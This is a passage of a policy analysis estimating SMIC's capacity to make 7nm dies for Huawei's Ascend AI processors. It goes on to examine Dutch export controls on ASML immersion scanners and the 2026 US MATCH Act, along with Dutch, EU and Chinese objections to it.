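Phone processors are good evidence of what SMIC can make, but Huawei's Ascend AI processors are less reliable because TSMC made many of their dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The Ascend 910B has one computing die, and the 910C has two.

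Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, according to the 2025 report by Patel and colleagues. The AI research organization Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC dies alongside memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. SMIC also made dies for the 910B and 910C, so the model name doesn't show which company made a chip's dies.

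The SemiAnalysis report put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those processors contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed during assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei needed at most about 2.8 million dies. The TSMC dies alone could therefore have covered everything Huawei shipped in those two years. Huawei did use some dies from SMIC, but the shipment totals give almost no indication of how many SMIC could make.

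SMIC's share matters more from 2026, as the TSMC stock runs out. The Ascend 950 uses N+3 dies of about 400 mm², compared with roughly 665 mm² in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more working ones from each SMIC wafer.

For 2025, Epoch AI estimates total output at 800,000 processors, close to the SemiAnalysis figure. For 2026 it estimates 1.5 million, which matches what the Wall Street Journal reported Huawei expected to ship:

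- 750,000 of the 950PR, a version with slower memory;
- 430,000 of the older 910C;
- 320,000 of the 950DT, which has faster memory.

SemiAnalysis had earlier forecast a far lower number for 2026, saying Huawei couldn't make even a million processors without more foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Huawei avoided part of that limit by designing the 950PR to work without HBM, so the higher number reflects a change of product as well as a larger supply of parts.

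### From wafers to processors

Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend, with a yield of 30%, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The estimate reached Wccftech through a fragment of the bank's report on social media, so it needs some caution. It is specific enough for a calculation, here for the 910C:

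1. At 7,000 wafers a month, SMIC makes 84,000 a year.
2. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm², allowing for waste at the round edge. That makes 6.7 million dies.
3. If 30% work, 2.0 million remain.
4. Each processor needs two, so there are enough for 1.0 million.
5. If 80% of those survive packaging, Huawei gets about 800,000 processors.

Yield depends on die size as well as process quality. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, the share of dies without any is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the die area in square centimeters. A 30% yield on a 665 mm² die implies a D of 0.18. Wccftech called that yield "abysmal". SemiAnalysis had heard a figure of about 0.14 for SMIC in 2023, and called it good. The two estimates are fairly close, since a D of 0.14 gives a yield of only 39% on a die that large, compared with 82% on a 140 mm² phone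 chip.

The table below changes only the defect density and keeps the 7,000 wafers a month and the packaging losses the same. For the Ascend 950, it uses 143 dies per wafer.

| Defects per cm² | Basis | 910C die yield | 910Cs per year | 950 die yield | 950s per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | TSMC's N5 and N6, as half of SMIC's 0.14 | 63% | 1.7 million | 76% | 3.6 million |
| 0.14 | SMIC, hearsay from 2023 | 39% | 1.1 million | 57% | 2.7 million |
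| 0.18 | Morgan Stanley's 30% | 30% | 0.8 million | 49% | 2.3 million |
| 0.26 | Epoch AI's example of a 70% yield on phone chips | 18% | 0.5 million | 35% | 1.7 million |

The same wafers could yield from half a million to 1.7 million 910Cs. The columns for the 950 are probably optimistic, because N+3 needs more patterning steps than N+2 and its defect density may be higher. The formula also doesn't account for chips that work but run too slowly. But Huawei can sell some flawed dies with the damaged parts switched off.

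### The competition for SMIC's wafers

Estimates of SMIC's total capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that its capacity for 7nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these numbers conservative. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei who put the whole country's output below 20,000 in February 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the gap may be the difference between capacity and actual output.

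The lower figure would still be enough for Huawei's AI processors. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. Even if only 30% of their dies work, SMIC needs about 5,200 wafers a month to make them. Phones may take more wafers. If Huawei sold an assumed 30 million phones a year with a chip the size of the Kirin 9030, SMIC would need about 7,000 wafers a month for those chips at Morgan Stanley's implied defect density.

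If Nikkei's figure is right, that leaves fewer than 8,000 wafers a month for every other Chinese designer of advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reported that one of them, Cambricon, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 and also depends on SMIC for its wafers. In July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described that capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. If capacity were 60,000 wafers a month, a shortage would be much less likely.

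Some relief may come from Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to it on government orders. Reuters sources expected Hua Hong to make several thousand 7nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

None of these estimates fully separates the effects of scanners, yield, other tools and memory on the shortfall. For Ascend, the evidence points most clearly to memory. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei could equip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Of the 1.5 million processors in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, only about 240,000 use HBM made in China.

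Low yield is the next largest quantifiable loss. If SMIC matched TSMC's defect density, it would get about twice as many 910Cs and about 1.5 times as many 950s from each wafer as Morgan Stanley's figure implies.

The evidence that scanners limit SMIC's 7nm output is weaker. If SMIC had more than 30 immersion scanners in 2023 and used them all for 7nm, they could have supported about 60,000 wafers a month, three times Nikkei's figure for all of China. Either the count is wrong, the scanners spend much of their time on older chips, or something else limits production. A shortage of etching and deposition machines is an obvious candidate, because the US has restricted their sale to SMIC's advanced plants since 2022. In 2023, though, SemiAnalysis alleged that SMIC was buying such machines for 28nm production and using them for 7nm. Scanners could become a tighter limit as SMIC moves from N+2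 to N+3, because each N+3 wafer needs more exposures.

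## Wider controls since September 2024

When the Dutch government began requiring export licenses for immersion scanners in 2023, it left out the NXT:1980i, which SMIC was probably using for its 7nm chips. It added that machine a year later, in an order that Reinette Klever, the minister for foreign trade, signed on September 2, 2024, and that took effect on September 7. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) adds a second entry for scanners to the national list. This entry has the same wavelength and resolution conditions as the first, but covers scanners with a dedicated chuck overlay (DCO) above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm.

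The order does not list specific models. By ASML's specifications, its range covers the 1970i and the 1980i but not the NXT:1965Ci immersion scanner, which falls just outside it at 2.5 nm. In the explanatory note, Klever argues that the controlled scanners can also help make chips with important military uses, but does not explain why the ministry had thought otherwise in 2023.

ASML called the order a technical change, which was accurate for sales to advanced Chinese plants. Those sales had required a US license, but that requirement lapsed once both models were on the Dutch list, so ASML applied to the Dutch government instead.

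For other sales, the license requirement was new. Unlike the US rule, the Dutch order applies regardless of a scanner's American content or what the buyer makes. ASML therefore now needs a license to send a 1980i to any customer outside the EU, including a Chinese factory that makes only 28nm chips.

The ministry expected nine license applications at the start and five a year after that. ASML probably sold China about 65 immersion scanners in 2024, so a single license must often cover several machines. A later Dutch order mentions the remaining term and value of existing licenses, which suggests that officials approve an amount of business over a set period rather than one scanner at a time.

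### The amendments of 2025

The next order dealt mostly with the equipment around the scanner. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) appeared in January and took effect on April 1, 2025. It added:

- equipment that raises the output of a controlled scanner by 1% or more, which for a 1980i means about three extra wafers an hour;
- software that calculates and corrects the patterns on DUV masks;
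- tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, if they fit into the machine that coats and develops the wafers or can switch wavelength within 25 milliseconds;
- inspection tools that find defects of 21 nm or smaller;
- further types of deposition and cleaning equipment.

The first item closes a way around the scanner rules, because a chipmaker that can't buy another scanner can still try to get more wafers from the ones it has. The measuring tools matter for multipatterning because a chipmaker has to detect errors of a nanometer or two to correct them.

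*Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), an order published in the Staatscourant on November 24, 2025, changed little for ASML. The European Commission had put scanners with a DCO of 1.50 nm or less on the EU control list, so the Dutch government removed them from the national list, with effect from November 15. The DCO range that includes the 1980i stayed on the Dutch list. A factory anywhere in the EU now needs a license to sell a used NXT:2000i to China, but the Dutch order applies to a used 1980i only if it leaves from the Netherlands. Another member state would need its own control to restrict exports of the 1980i from its territory.

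### What ASML could still sell and repair

None of these orders is an outright ban. ASML could still sell immersion scanners to Chinese factories that made older chips if the Dutch government approved, and it could apply for licenses to keep its installed machines running.

The Dutch orders control servicing through specially designed parts, software for using the machine, and the technology needed to use it. Servicing has no separate entry. The orders adopt the EU's definitions, under which "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair. ASML therefore needs a license to send a replacement lens module, a software update or a confidential repair manual to China. It doesn't need one for an ordinary bolt, or for the labor of an engineer who brings nothing on the list and passes on no controlled know-how.

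A scanner needs this support because it loses accuracy as its parts wear. Each laser pulse erodes the electrodes in the discharge chamber and uses up some of the fluorine in the gas, so technicians must refresh the gas and eventually replace the chamber. The ultraviolet light slowly damages the optics. Thousands of wafers a day wear down the tables that hold them, and an uneven table bends the wafer during exposure. Sensors drift and need recalibrating.

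Production of 7nm chips would probably suffer before production of older ones. ASML's guideline limits the scanner's contribution to overlay error at 7nm to 2.5 nm, the same figure the company guarantees when a wafer moves between two 1980Di machines. A factory can gain some margin by returning each wafer to the same machine and table, where the guaranteed error is 1.6 nm, but wafers then have to wait until that machine is free. A scanner that drifts too far for 7nm could still print 28nm layers. How soon production suffers would depend on the owner's stock of spare parts and what its own technicians can do. The owner could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running.

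### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of the US Congress proposed to close both openings. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, introduced the Senate bill on April 13 with one other Republican and two Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would work in four steps:

1. The Commerce and State Departments list the equipment that China can't yet make in sufficient quantity and quality, and the Chinese factories to cut off.
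2. American diplomats press the governments of other supplier countries, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to deny licenses for the listed equipment anywhere in China and for any tools going to the listed factories.
3. After 150 days, the departments certify for each country either that it has done so or that diplomacy has failed.
4. Where diplomacy has failed, the Commerce Department imposes the restrictions itself on that country's exports.

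The bill's equipment list includes all immersion scanners from the start, so Chinese factories making older chips would also lose access to them. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China.

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, offered a replacement text for the House version a week later. The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) keeps the same steps but is milder in several ways.

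| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Exports of listed equipment to China | licenses denied | presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | licenses denied | license required |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

The extensions shorten the gap between the deadlines from 90 days to 60. A "presumption of denial" lets officials make exceptions, whereas the Senate bill requires them to refuse. The House text is inconsistent on servicing. The clause that imposes the license sets no standard for granting it, but a later clause requires officials to certify every year that they judge servicing applications by the same standard as exports, which would apply the presumption of denial to servicing too.

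The Senate bill names five Chinese companies in its opening statement: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Its binding definitions cover all five, their affiliates, and companies that have a joint research agreement with one of them. The House substitute names no companies but refers to a section of the 2023 defense act that lists SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. It covers those three only if they were already under US restrictions on January 1, 2026. It would also cover any Huawei or Hua Hong plant that makes advanced chips. If Hua Hong starts 7nm production by the end of 2026, as Reuters' sources expected, the plant making those chips would be covered.

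The House text doesn't name immersion scanners either. It refers to an entry for lithography machines on the US control list and deletes one of the entry's conditions, apparently the one on overlay. That would leave only the 45 nm resolution test, which every immersion scanner meets, including the 1965Ci that the Dutch orders don't cover.

### How US law would reach a Dutch machine

The deadline carries the threat that Washington would apply US law to ASML's scanners whatever the Dutch government decided. A manufacturer can avoid the de minimis rule by removing American parts from its machines.

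The foreign direct product rule is much harder to escape because it depends on how a product is made. If a company makes something abroad with controlled American software or technology, or in a plant whose main equipment derives from them, US law can apply to the product even if it contains no American parts. The United States used this rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips.

Both bills combine the two rules and add a third test, which covers any foreign machine containing a chip "presumptively designed or produced" with technology, software or equipment under US control. A scanner has many chips in its sensors, motors and computers, and chipmakers almost everywhere use American design software or factory tools, so the test would cover almost any scanner ASML could build. Because the test is presumptive, US officials would not have to trace the history of each chip.

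The bills also offer a more direct method: the Commerce Department could let ASML buy American components only on condition that the finished machine does not go to China. Cymer's lasers are an obvious target, since the House text lists deep-ultraviolet light sources among the parts for officials to examine. This method would work even if a Dutch court or government refused to recognize American jurisdiction over the scanner, because the lasers start out in the United States.

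### The defense bill

Supporters looked for a larger bill to attach the proposal to. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) cited reports that senators would add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, along with two bills on AI chips. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would have them tracked after export.

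In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, Reiners (2026) writes that the MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until November, when new revelations about Nvidia chips smuggled into China strengthened its supporters. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the bill, backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed and expected the package to be released within days.

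The version for the defense bill seems to mix the two April texts. It gives allies 150 days, as the Senate bill does, but its servicing rules are closer to the House substitute. Faisal reported that negotiators softened those rules so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China instead of facing a ban. Only the final text will show whether the five-year expiry survived. As of December 5, Congress had not held its final vote. In the Taiwanese news report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 葉 (2026) expected the vote before the year-end recess.

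A law would still leave the president some latitude. Reiners points out that Donald Trump has tried to keep good relations with Xi Jinping and could decline to enforce the toughest provisions. The Senate text provides one way to do this by letting officials certify an ally whose policies have "the same practical effect" as the American ones. Officials would have difficulty claiming this for the Netherlands if it kept approving 1980i sales to Chinese factories. A later administration could take a harder line under the same law.

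### The dispute over the bill

Ricketts argues that stopping China from building its own chip industry requires keeping advanced chipmaking equipment out of the country. The case for a countrywide rule is stronger than for another list of factories, because the same 1980i can print 28nm or 7nm chips. A countrywide ban would remove the need to check for the kind of diversion that SemiAnalysis alleged at SMIC. In June 2026, some in the United States suspected that even an EUV machine had reached China, which ASML denied. The drawback of a ban is that Chinese factories with no advanced production would also lose their supplier, a disruption the Dutch government had tried to avoid in 2023.

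Dutch ministers object above all to the United States deciding what ASML may export. By late June they had gone to Washington twice to discuss the bill (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*), and there was a parallel effort in Brussels (DutchReview, *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*). The Dutch royal family also lobbied against the bill, Reiners writes. In November the government formally rejected it, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, 2026, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*). It told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On November 26, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will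 not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

The MATCH Act would leave the Dutch less choice than they had in 2024, though its sponsors can argue that it puts diplomacy first and lets allies impose the controls themselves. In 2024 the Dutch only had to list the 1980i, and they remained free to approve individual sales. Under the bill, the US would also judge how the Dutch minister decided the applications. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, has said that allies should settle export controls by consultation. According to 葉, a senior European official said the White House had answered such complaints by calling the bill an initiative of Congress.

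China accounts for about 20% of ASML's expected revenue in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, citing the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. JPMorgan estimates a loss of 10% of the company's revenue in 2028, according to 葉.

Both April texts would still let ASML do some business in China, although Sjoerdsma warned that it might be unable to do any. ASML could supply existing foreign-owned factories and sell dry scanners to Chinese companies outside the restricted group. But the Senate bill's clause on affiliates and research partners could make that group very large.

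ASML has also argued that a blockade would backfire by speeding up China's own toolmaking, according to the Chinese technology news site 快科技 (*美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*, 2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its output on an unproven domestic scanner. If it can't buy from ASML, a domestic toolmaker gains a customer and the production data it needs to find and fix faults. The bills aim to prevent this by also denying Chinese toolmakers foreign components such as lasers and optics.

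A July 2026 report that a Shanghai company had begun mass production of immersion scanners only partly supports ASML's position. If the report is right, the company reached that stage while ASML was still selling immersion scanners in China, so the effort began without a full ban. A ban could still speed it up. The start of production also doesn't show what overlay the machines achieve or how many wafers they expose between breakdowns, and a 7nm line depends on both.

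The Senate bill contains a usable test for whether China has become self-reliant. China would have to make enough machines to meet 75% of the demand from China and the other restricted countries. A chipmaker elsewhere would also have to judge those machines at least as good overall as the market leader's, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision. Based on China's 2024 purchases, which stockpiling inflated, meeting the quantity requirement would take about 50 immersion scanners a year.

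China's government opposes the bill as an attack on world trade. Chow reported that Liu Chang, spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains "serves no one's interest". The complaint has some merit for factories that make older chips, but China has used export controls in the same way. When it restricted rare earths in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies suffered too. Reiners thinks China could retaliate against the Netherlands if the United States forces ASML to stop servicing machines it is contracted to maintain. However, China announced no countermeasure when the Dutch revoked ASML's license.
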